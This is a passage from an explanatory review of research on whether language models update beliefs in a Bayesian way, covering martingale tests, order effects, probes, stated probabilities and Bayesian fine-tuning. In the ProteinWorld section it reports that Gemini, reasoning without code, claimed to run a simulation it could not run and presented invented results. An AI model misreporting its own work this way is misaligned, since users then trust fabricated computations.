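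Changing the activity at one layer altered the answers in a regular way, which is stronger evidence of use than a probe can give. The evidence for Bayes' rule is weaker. As in the earlier formula for memorising tasks, Bayes' rule requires α = 0, but the fitted formula gives later examples less weight. The formula also has the form of an ordinary logistic regression, so it is compatible with the curve-fitting view. A constant added to the log odds need not belong to the prior, since one extra piece of evidence would have the same effect.

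Every example pointed to the same personality, so the prompts did not test the important case of conflicting evidence. Under Bayes' rule, ten answers in character and ten equally informative answers out of character should roughly cancel, and the fitted constants could predict what happens with other mixtures. The steering strengths left out of the fit were also mostly between strengths used in the fit. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards 50 percent, even after many examples. One other model, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering.

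### Comparing numbers with ordinary text

The number experiments can detect errors that the text experiments would miss. When the mean jumps from 300 to 700, a researcher can calculate the forecasts of several observers and see which one the model resembles. With stories and personalities, researchers can show that the model's activity contains a useful summary and that changing this activity affects the answers, but they have no correct posterior to compare the summary with.

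Numbers are also unusually informative. In the example above, a single 700 favoured a change by 750 to 1. When Jerpelea planted a variable in ordinary-looking text, each token gave only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about it, enough to double the odds on the right state every 7 to 14 tokens. A model could respond well to a sudden jump between numbers and still combine many weak clues badly.

Jerpelea's method could help close the gap because it supplies a correct posterior for text. Results from a pretrained model would be harder to interpret than Jerpelea's results from small transformers, since the pretrained model would first have to learn from the prompt how the variable behaves. But researchers could then apply the test suggested for Mess3, in which they change a belief partway through a document and examine the later forecasts.

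## Whether language models' predictions are consistent as examples accumulate

The hypotheses here are again about what produced the current input. Even when a language model's prior over them is unknown, Bayes' rule requires its predictions to be consistent with one another in certain ways. Researchers can check this using only the model's next-token probabilities, and one failed check can rule out a whole family of priors.

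### When order carries no information

Data are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their probability. In the coin game, heads followed by tails has a probability of 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16, and so does tails followed by heads. A forecaster therefore needs only the counts of heads and tails. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that the statistician Bruno de Finetti meant exchangeability to describe what the forecaster knows, not a physical property of the sequence.

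By de Finetti's theorem, if someone's probabilities for an endless sequence of coin flips are exchangeable, they match those of a Bayesian who thinks a single coin produces every flip and has a prior over its bias. Only one prior gives this match. According to *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), de Finetti's 1929 proof covered only data with two possible values, but the theorem holds much more generally.

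The sequence has to be infinite. A shuffled pair of one red card and one black card is exchangeable, because both orders are equally likely. But no prior over coins could guarantee two different results, because two flips of even a fair coin differ only half the time.

The forecaster need not consider any hypotheses about coins. Suppose a program starts with a list of one head and one tail, picks an entry at random, adds a copy of it to the list, and repeats. After n picks, h of them heads, its next pick is a head with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). A Bayesian who starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely would give the same probability after seeing h heads in n flips. The theorem guarantees that a matching prior exists, but not that the forecaster represents it.

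### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

Testing every possible order of the examples is impractical, so researchers often test the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. This property requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of its predictions after seeing one more example sampled from its own predictive distribution.

After one head in the coin game, the forecast probability of another head is 0.68. A second head would raise it to 0.765, and a tail would lower it to 0.50. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.68, which matches the current forecast, as it must. If a second head raised the forecast to 0.90 instead, the average would be 0.77. The forecaster could then predict, before seeing the next flip, that its forecast would rise on average, so it should already have raised it.

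Some forecasters pass this test even though order affects their forecasts. For example, a forecaster might give recent flips more weight by moving the forecast a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail. From 0.68, the next forecast is 0.712 or 0.612, and the weighted average is again 0.68. But starting from 0.50, the forecast ends at 0.29 after ten heads followed by ten tails, and at 0.71 if the tails come first.

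A perfect Bayesian can also fail the test when order matters. In Mess3, the process with three hidden states, the correct probability of another A right after an A is 0.67. The forecasts that follow give A an average probability of only 0.62, because the hidden state may have changed by then. The test therefore applies only to a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable.

The table sets out what such a Bayesian would do and what we might expect from a mapping fitted to ordinary text.

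| Change to the input | Bayesian, exchangeable data | Fitted mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples in a new order | Same forecast | Forecast may change, since order matters in most text |
| The model's own continuations added | Same forecast on average | Small errors may build up |
| Four times as many examples | About half the uncertainty about the source | No fixed rate |

The last column is much vaguer than the middle one, since a fitted mapping could also behave exactly like the Bayesian.

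### Letting models continue the data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released in 2023 or earlier. They used three kinds of data:

- coin flips with a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of the outcome written as 1
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
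- invented patient records listing a symptom and a diagnosis

The researchers stated in the prompts that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. Each model received 20 to 100 observations and then generated more, one at a time, adding each new value to the input for the next. The researchers usually collected 200 continuations. They checked whether the average value changed between the first and second halves, and whether later values depended on earlier ones in a way that violates the martingale property. For comparison, they ran the same checks on continuations from a Bayesian model.

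With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models passed the consistency test when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 flips. In a longer test of Llama 2 and Mistral, with 100 flips in the prompt and 1,000 generated, the continuations kept drifting towards 1, so the models were changing their forecasts in a predictable direction without receiving any outside information.

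Falck and colleagues accept that long runs are a harsh test. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction on just 1 percent of steps, 63 percent of 100-step runs will contain at least one departure. Failures on short runs are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian prediction. After 100 numbers with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed within the next 50 numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

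GPT-3.5 had a different problem with the normal distribution. The prompt gave the variance as 1, but the numbers the model generated had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who accepts the stated variance must forecast a variance of at least 1, whatever their prior over the mean, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to the spread.

### How quickly uncertainty shrinks

Falck and colleagues also measured how much the models' continuations differed from one another. A Bayesian who has seen few flips is unsure of the coin's bias, so the share of heads may vary widely between their continuations. This spread should roughly halve when the number of observed flips quadruples and the continuations grow in proportion.

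For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate, although GPT-3 departed from it in individual runs. GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few coin flips and underconfident after many. A strong prior near the coin's true bias could explain only the early confidence, because it would have made the model confident after many flips too.

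GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models in the study with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and they generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest this training made the forecasts less Bayesian. When they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on similar data instead, it came closer to the martingale property but still failed some checks.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The evidence rules out Bayesian inference that assumes the observations are independent, as the prompt states. But like the earlier test in which the mean jumped from 300 to 700, it doesn't rule out Bayesian inference that assumes the source will change.

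### The cost of order effects

The order of examples clearly affects language models, but the size of the effect varies. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that a very high proportion of test items are sensitive to how material with no natural order is arranged. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a smaller effect in text classification and linear regression, where the loss typically varied between orders by about 11 percent of its average.

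In the current version of *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that order effects worsen predictions by a measurable amount and don't simply refute the Bayesian account. They measure the extra log loss relative to a Bayesian forecaster. They prove that the average extra loss over different orders has two parts: the extra loss that remains after averaging the forecasts from all the orders, and the loss added by using a single order instead of that average.

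For example, suppose the examples are one head and one tail, so the correct forecast is 0.50. A model gives 0.60 if the head came last and 0.40 if the tail did. The average forecast is 0.50, so the first part is zero. But each forecast has an extra loss of 0.029 bits, all of it due to order.

Measured this way, the errors can be small. With 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models had extra losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction on coin flips, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits on data with four possible symbols. The extra loss due to order also depends on the task. Averaging over orders reduced Qwen's loss by only 0.0023 nats per question on a multiple-choice test, but by about 0.10 nats per token when the model answered questions from a set of documents.

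Chlon and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much forecasts can vary with the order of the examples for a given extra loss. Even at a small extra loss of 0.020 bits, the limit allows a typical difference of 17 percentage points between forecasts from two orders of the same coin flips.

They also compared the models with forecasters that don't weigh hypotheses. The simplest uses the raw frequency, so after four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of zero. When there were few examples, the models' averaged forecasts were much closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequency, because they gave some probability to outcomes that had not yet appeared. But adding one to each count before calculating the frequency gives almost the same result as the Bayesian forecast. The models' forecasts were not consistently closer to the Bayesian reference than to this rule, which is itself Bayesian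 under a uniform prior.

The regression results are better evidence that the models adjust their uncertainty. A best-fit line gives nearly the same central forecast as Bayes' rule, but it leaves out the extra uncertainty from having few examples. In at least 85 percent of cases, the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the best-fit line's, but they were still far from matching them exactly. With four examples, the smaller Qwen model's forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.77 bits and from the best-fit line's by 1.43 bits.

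### Whether the reply rescues beliefs

Chlon and colleagues defend Bayes' rule as a standard for judging forecasts, but their argument weakens the claim that a model holds beliefs. De Finetti's theorem provides a prior over fixed sources only when forecasts are exchangeable. Without exchangeability, the claim becomes that the model computes a function close to the posterior predictive, which someone who sees the model as fitting a curve can accept. Chlon and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers contain literal posteriors.

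Averaging forecasts over different orders of the examples doesn't restore the belief either. In the example with forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60, the correct forecast of 0.50 is the average of two runs, and neither run produces it. Averaging can also hide errors that depend on order.

The models may still have an approximate belief, and their activity provides some evidence for one. Linear probes recovered the numbers of heads and flips almost perfectly from Qwen and Llama. The researchers then copied part of the smaller Qwen model's activity from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the balance between the two possible answers 85 to 88 percent of the way to its value for the first prompt, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model evidently uses something like a count, but a count fits either description, as the list of revealed pairs did in the matching task.

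Order effects also depend on training. When Chlon and colleagues reset the position labels that mark where each example sits in Qwen's prompt, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, but predictions became slightly worse. They then trained small transformers on coin flips alone. Order had only a tiny effect on the transformers with position labels and, as the design guaranteed, none on those without. Similarly, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a transformer that was trained on known priors and whose design allowed order to matter. The transformer's forecasts for different orders were about 25 times closer to one another than to the exact Bayesian answer.

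Transformers can learn to ignore the order of examples when order carries no information in training. Order probably affects language models more because they are trained on text, where it usually matters. A Bayesian would say that the model's prior includes sources that produce data in a meaningful order. The curve-fitting description requires only that the function learned from text remains sensitive to order when the input is a set of examples.

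### Coin flips and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured the probabilities that several open models gave to "heads" and "tails" after different prompts. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model was instruction-tuned. The other models mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing the models example flips worked much better. Three flips brought their predictions noticeably closer to the true probability, although 100 flips did not remove the error completely.

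Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors and say that the updating itself is broadly Bayesian. They tested the updating on 100 coin flips, with a 75 percent chance of heads in the first half and 25 percent in the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes the coin's bias is fixed, did not fit the models' forecasts. A version that multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a constant γ at each step fitted much better, and in some cases almost perfectly.

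They call this a slight discount, but most of the fitted values of γ imply a very short memory, because the total weight of all past flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

| Model | γ | Maximum total weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

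When all past flips together count for at most two, the forecast depends almost entirely on the last few results, and its uncertainty stops shrinking almost immediately. The coin changed halfway through every sequence, which may have favoured a short memory, so the same models might use more of the evidence if the coin stayed the same. Discounting older flips this way passes the martingale test exactly, even though it makes their order matter a great deal. A model could therefore pass Falck and colleagues' main checks while using only a few flips.

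Giving older examples less weight can be correct when the source drifts, but the rate at which Gemma discounts them would suit a coin whose bias changes almost completely every few flips, which is an odd assumption. A simpler explanation seems to be that Gemma learned to copy recent patterns.

Larger models don't necessarily make better forecasts. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their forecasts with those of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior. Larger models' forecasts differed more clearly between coins of different bias, but they frequently went too far towards 0 or 100 percent. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50 percent.

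### Models that read their own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied multiple-choice questions, a more typical use of a language model than coin flips. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in its context. These answers add no outside information, so under the martingale property the average probabilities should stay the same.

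Kim and colleagues found that language models' predictions shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early shift mostly disappeared when the researchers first collected five independent answers to the ordinary question and put them in the prompt. They compare the shift to a warm-up period, after which the model reaches a coherent belief.

Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept for the basic procedure. On one set of common-sense questions, the model got 78 percent right when asked directly. With repeated answers and no starting examples, it settled on stable answers, but only 50 percent were right. With five starting examples, accuracy returned to 78 percent.

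Copying could also produce this stability. The program that copies random entries from its own list satisfies the martingale property at every step, and each new entry moves its forecast less than the one before. If a language model reproduced the proportions of its earlier answers, its forecasts would settle in much the same way, whether or not those answers reflected a belief about the question. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar feedback process but interpret the earlier answers as a summary of the model's uncertainty.

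They also fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. This greatly reduced the drift and left accuracy roughly unchanged when the prompt included starting answers. The effect on calibration (how well probabilities match the frequency of correct answers) was mixed. As Kim and colleagues say, the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of Bayesian inference. For example, a forecaster who always gives the same wrong answer with complete confidence satisfies it.

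### Recovering a prior from generated data

If a model's forecasts are exchangeable, its continuations can be used to recover the prior that de Finetti's theorem guarantees. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) does this for small transformers trained on known tasks, using a method called predictive Monte Carlo. For a coin-flipping task, the transformer generates a long continuation, and the researchers calculate the coin's apparent bias from the whole sequence. Each repetition gives one draw from the implied posterior, or from the prior if the prompt is empty.

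Sampling long continuations can distinguish beliefs that lead to the same initial forecast. Before any flips, someone certain that a coin is fair forecasts a 0.50 chance of heads. So does someone who thinks it is equally likely to be either of two coins, one that lands heads 80 percent of the time and one that does so 20 percent of the time. Long continuations sampled from the first person's forecasts contain about 50 percent heads, whereas each one sampled from the second person's contains about 80 percent or about 20 percent.

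Aswadi and colleagues first tested a transformer trained on coins of every possible bias. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered biases closely followed the correct posterior, which is centred on 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Draws from an empty prompt matched the uniform prior used in training.

They then returned to memorised tasks. For a transformer trained on eight regression tasks, the method recovered a prior concentrated on those eight. With more training tasks, the posterior moved towards that of the general rule. With 32 tasks, the posterior approached that of the general rule during training and later moved back towards the memorised list. Researchers had already found these patterns in the transformers' predictions, and this method showed that they also appear in the implied distribution over tasks.

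The method has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. When the transformer trained on eight regression tasks was given a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorised list nor the general rule. The transformer may have had some other posterior, or its predictions may have been too inconsistent to imply any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which, because there is no practical test yet for whether a trained transformer meets the method's conditions.

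The same problem is likely to be worse for language models. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if the sequences it generates are exchangeable, and Falck and colleagues found that they often aren't. Even passing the martingale test would not make the results meaningful. For example, if a forecaster with a fading memory kept generating flips, its forecast would move until it reached 0 or 1, and the flips would become all heads or all tails. Predictive Monte Carlo would then recover a prior in which each coin lands either always heads or always tails, even though the forecaster gives sensible answers about ordinary coins.

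## Whether the probabilities that models state obey Bayes' rule

The probabilities that a language model states in words need not have the same inconsistencies as its next-token probabilities, because the model can write out a calculation before it answers. Reasoning models do this routinely, and it greatly affects how well their stated probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

### Bets that expose inconsistent probabilities

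In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models state are consistent with one another, which is a more basic requirement than updating correctly. They used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 percent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55 percent chance that someone else would. A gambler who bought a $1 ticket on each outcome at those prices would pay $1.05 and get back $1 whoever won.

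The researchers checked three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one. A stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one. Gemini broke this rule when it gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbas on a certain date and an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. Two descriptions of the same event must also get the same probability.

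When each question had its own chat, Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B mostly broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios. When the earlier answers stayed in the context, violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The first result probably exaggerates the problem. The models' answers contained some randomness, and the researchers counted any mismatch, however small. Some paired descriptions also differ in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily, for example, without striking it down. The second result may show little more than that models can subtract, since a model that can see its earlier answer of 50 percent only has to take it away from 100. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models have no lasting representation that all the chats share. On that view, a model produces a new number for each question and can make it consistent only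 with numbers already in the text.

### Updating with and without written reasoning

The same study tested updating in two games. In 20 Questions, a model tried to identify an animal and estimated how well each candidate fitted all the answers so far. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, so the researchers tested whether the model's estimates were consistent with each other. They asked the model separately how likely each answer was for each animal, combined those numbers using Bayes' rule, and compared the results with its overall estimates.

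The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct posterior. A program generates proteins, their attributes and the experiments that measure them. The prompt gives the prior, all the probability distributions and the results so far, and the model must state each protein's probability. In one example with four equally likely proteins, an experiment measured an attribute at −1.47, a value that only two of the proteins could plausibly have produced.

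| | Xylocorein | Nebulase |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the attribute | −0.78 | 0.94 |
| Variance of the attribute | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Likelihood of −1.47 | 0.354 | 0.012 |
| Correct posterior | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.033 |

Without reasoning, none of the five models tested (two from 2024 and three from 2026) updated accurately in either game. In ProteinWorld, the weaker models did no better than random guessing, while the newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability, as Gemma did here. In both games, the models' final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian reasoner that chose its own questions or experiments.

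Reasoning made a much larger difference than using a newer model. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the correct posteriors in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with itself for up to ten questions.

In its written reasoning, Gemma listed the four proteins, calculated the likelihood of the measurement for each, multiplied by the prior and rescaled the results to add up to one. When the models went wrong, they had usually made an arithmetic error or run out of space. They also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens.

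### Posteriors that no formula gives

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes affect one another in complicated ways, and no formula gives the posterior. The usual way to estimate it is to simulate many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
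| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified simulation as the right method, described running a simulation it could not run, and reported invented results. When the prompt ruled out simulation, Gemini often replaced uncertain attributes with their averages. It then gave zero probability to two proteins that should have had a combined 42 percent, and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Gemma went straight to rough approximations without inventing a simulation.

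With access to Python, Gemini wrote a program that drew a million random cases for each protein, and its answers were nearly correct. Across all the runs with code, it did about as well as the exact Bayesian.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that newer models may no longer need outside programs to update their probabilities. One such program keeps the list of animals in 20 Questions and asks the model only how likely individual answers are. Reasoning models found the animal about as often with a simple prompt as with this program. But that comparison measured correct guesses, and a model can guess well with inaccurate probabilities.

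### What a written calculation shows

When Gemma solves the simple protein problem, it writes out a distribution over hypotheses in its text. Each protein has its own line of working, and the final answer depends on those lines. A model could also read a posterior from its earlier text and use it as the next prior. A one-layer transformer cannot do this step-by-step updating in its activations. The Bayesian description is literally true of the model and its text together.

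Someone who sees neural networks as curve fitting can accept all of this. The weights still define a fixed mapping from the text so far to the next token, and applying it repeatedly produces the calculation. On this view, training has fitted a function that performs the calculation. When Gemini uses Python, the calculation itself happens outside the network.

I think the curve-fitting account is enough to explain the ProteinWorld results, because the prompt supplies the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods. A student who knows the formula could solve these problems without having any beliefs about proteins. The results show that models can calculate a posterior, but not how they weigh explanations that the prompt doesn't list.

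Models can also follow other updating rules on request. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models judge historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. One of their rules was

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With β = 2, evidence that favours guilt by 4 to 1 counts as 16 to 1. Large models changed their verdicts roughly as each rule predicts, while small ones did so unreliably. If a model can overreact to evidence on request, we can infer little from its ability to follow Bayes' rule on request about how it handles evidence when it isn't given a rule.

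Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not fully work either. Cheng and colleagues report that the order of the evidence still affected the models' verdicts. The prompts described the evidence in words, so the models had to estimate how strong each piece was.

### Asking directly and through a latent variable

A model's answers can be checked for consistency even when it has to choose its own numbers. The law of total probability says that

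P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where z runs over all the possible values of a latent variable. The coin forecast after one head, 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, is an example.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this law to test seven recent models. One problem asked whether a textile plant would close. A newspaper had reported that it would not, and the latent variable was whether that newspaper was careful or careless. The correct probabilities are:

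| Newspaper | Probability | Chance of closure if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.258 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Careless | 0.742 | 0.374 | 0.278 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.307 |

Each model gave the probability of closure directly and, in separate chats, the four numbers in the middle columns. Potash measured the gap, in log odds, between the direct answer and the total. If a model's total is 0.307, a gap of 0.08 means a direct answer of either about 0.32 or about 0.29, and a gap of 0.37 means either about 0.39 or about 0.23.

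| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
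| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, and the persistent gap leaves out differences caused by wording. If the gaps for the three wordings are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the model's answers are unstable but agree on average, whereas a gap of 0.3 every time means they conflict under every wording. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but more of Gemini's is persistent, so averaging several answers would help GLM more. DeepSeek's persistent gap is high, even though its answers were almost exactly consistent on most problems, because the measure gives extra weight to large gaps.

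The mean gaps come from 90 comparisons per model and the persistent gaps from 83, too few to show whether GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 is more consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, but larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models.

The gaps depended heavily on the type of problem. On the simpler problems that stated every number, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055. On the hardest problems, which described probabilities in words such as "almost always" and linked several claims, Haiku's mean gap reached 0.80. We would expect this from models that have learned a calculation but have more trouble supplying its inputs.

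GPT-6.1 Sol's mean gap stayed below 0.17 on every type of problem, so it must have turned the same words into similar numbers in separate chats. Either a stable prior or a stable mapping from words to numbers would explain that.

One of DeepSeek's mistakes also looks like a calculation error. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging on it. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly (132 of 196). Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605, so it seems to have used the wrong formula rather than held a mistaken belief about batteries.

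Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent, either between models or between wordings of the same question. This doesn't contradict the protein results, which compared reasoning with no reasoning.

### Beliefs in the activity and beliefs in words

A model's internal activity may contain a better estimate than the one it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information. In one game, the opponent was one of two types that chose actions at different rates. If the first type plays action A 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, for example, then under Bayes' rule each A adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds that the opponent is the first type.

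The researchers trained linear probes to read the opponent's type from the models' activity, and also asked the models directly. They then measured how closely the changes in each belief correlated with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds, the beliefs from the probes followed Bayes' rule considerably better than the stated ones, but this advantage faded as the probes' correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10. In a poker game and a hidden-identity game, the correlation fell that far by the third turn.

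The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from many games with known answers and the models' stated beliefs had no such training. But this training doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy, since a similar predictor trained on the raw information in the prompt identified the opponent's type little better than chance.

Part of the later decline could also come from the probes. After eight actions that each favour one type by 4 to 1, the odds are 65,536 to 1. Training a probe to name the type does almost nothing to make it register a further increase.

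The models used this information only partially. Pushing the activity in a probe's direction moved their play towards the intended strategy in about 70 percent of trials of the first game, compared with 50 percent by chance. In about 95 percent of those games, the best response to the belief decoded by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play.

Beliefs read from a model's activity can also be inconsistent with each other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked probes' probabilities for pairs of statements against four coherence conditions. At most 0.206 percent of pairs met all four. The test is strict because some conditions set upper limits close to zero, which small errors can exceed.

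### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Developers can also train models to update on new evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task with five rounds. In each round, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The user's preferences about price, duration and so on are hidden from the model, and there are 624 possible sets of them. Models without this training improved little after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

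The researchers fine-tuned three models in two ways, either on the users' true choices or on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy on new sets of flights.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B, round 1 | Gemma 2 9B, round 5 | Llama 3 8B, round 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| True choices | 50% | 61% | 62% | 53% |
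| Bayesian's guesses | 57% | 76% | 75% | 68% |
| Exact Bayesian, for comparison | 58% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian's guesses than from users' true choices, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Training on true choices should also lead to the posterior predictive, given enough data, by the theorem about the lowest loss. But a user's first choice often depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, which makes it a noisy training target. The Bayesian's guess depends only on information that the model also has, so it is probably easier to learn from.

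*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined how this training changed the models internally. The Gemma version trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the exact Bayesian 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on true choices. Linear probes also recovered the correct beliefs about preferences more accurately from the first version. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either.

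The researchers then altered the beliefs and checked whether the recommendations changed when, and only when, they should. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52, where chance is 0.50. The alteration had to cover 33 positions and eight layers, because changing a single position in one layer had no effect.

Applying the exact decision rule to the beliefs that the probes found raised agreement with the Bayesian only from 84 to 86 percent for the Bayes-trained model, but from 69 to 78 percent for the other model. The Bayes-trained model therefore already uses its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from inaccurate beliefs.

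It is less clear how the model forms those beliefs. Agreement fell to 56 percent when the researchers restricted attention so that the model could only pass a belief from one round to the next, and to 68 percent when it could only gather all the evidence at once. The model therefore seems to rely more on gathering evidence than on turning each posterior into the next prior. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", but the results are still much better evidence of a usable belief than correct recommendations alone would be.

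### Whether the skill transfers

Qiu and colleagues report that the training also helped with recommending hotels and with shopping for real products online, where an exact Bayesian model would be hard to build. Recommending hotels is similar to recommending flights, but the shopping result suggests that the models learned something more general than a formula for flights. Both tasks still involve inferring a user's preferences from choices.

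Other studies found narrower transfer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) fine-tuned models to revise their answers after a prompt withdrew some evidence. This helped considerably on the kind of problem used in training, but on other kinds it only modestly improved, on average, how often models kept answers that should not change.

When Cheng and colleagues trained small models on the formula with α and β, the skill transferred best to Bayes' rule and worst to a rule for biased reasoning. But α and β ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and Bayes' rule, where both equal 1, is in the middle of that range, where fitting a curve would also give good results.

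Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether training a model to state accurate probabilities also improves its decisions, and the reverse. In one task, the model estimated the chance of severe hail and decided whether to issue a warning. If the penalty is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed storm, it should warn whenever the chance is above 20 percent. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for accurate probabilities, for good decisions, or for both.

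Rewarding a model for accurate probabilities made its stated probabilities more accurate but improved its decisions in a separate chat much less. When good decisions were rewarded instead, the decisions improved and the stated probabilities stayed almost as inaccurate as before. The training seems to have fitted two largely separate mappings from the same evidence, because if both answers came from one posterior in the model's activity, a better posterior should have improved both. Training on probabilities did improve decisions in all three of the study's tasks when the model stated its probability first and that probability was still in its context when it chose.

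## Fine-tuning as new evidence

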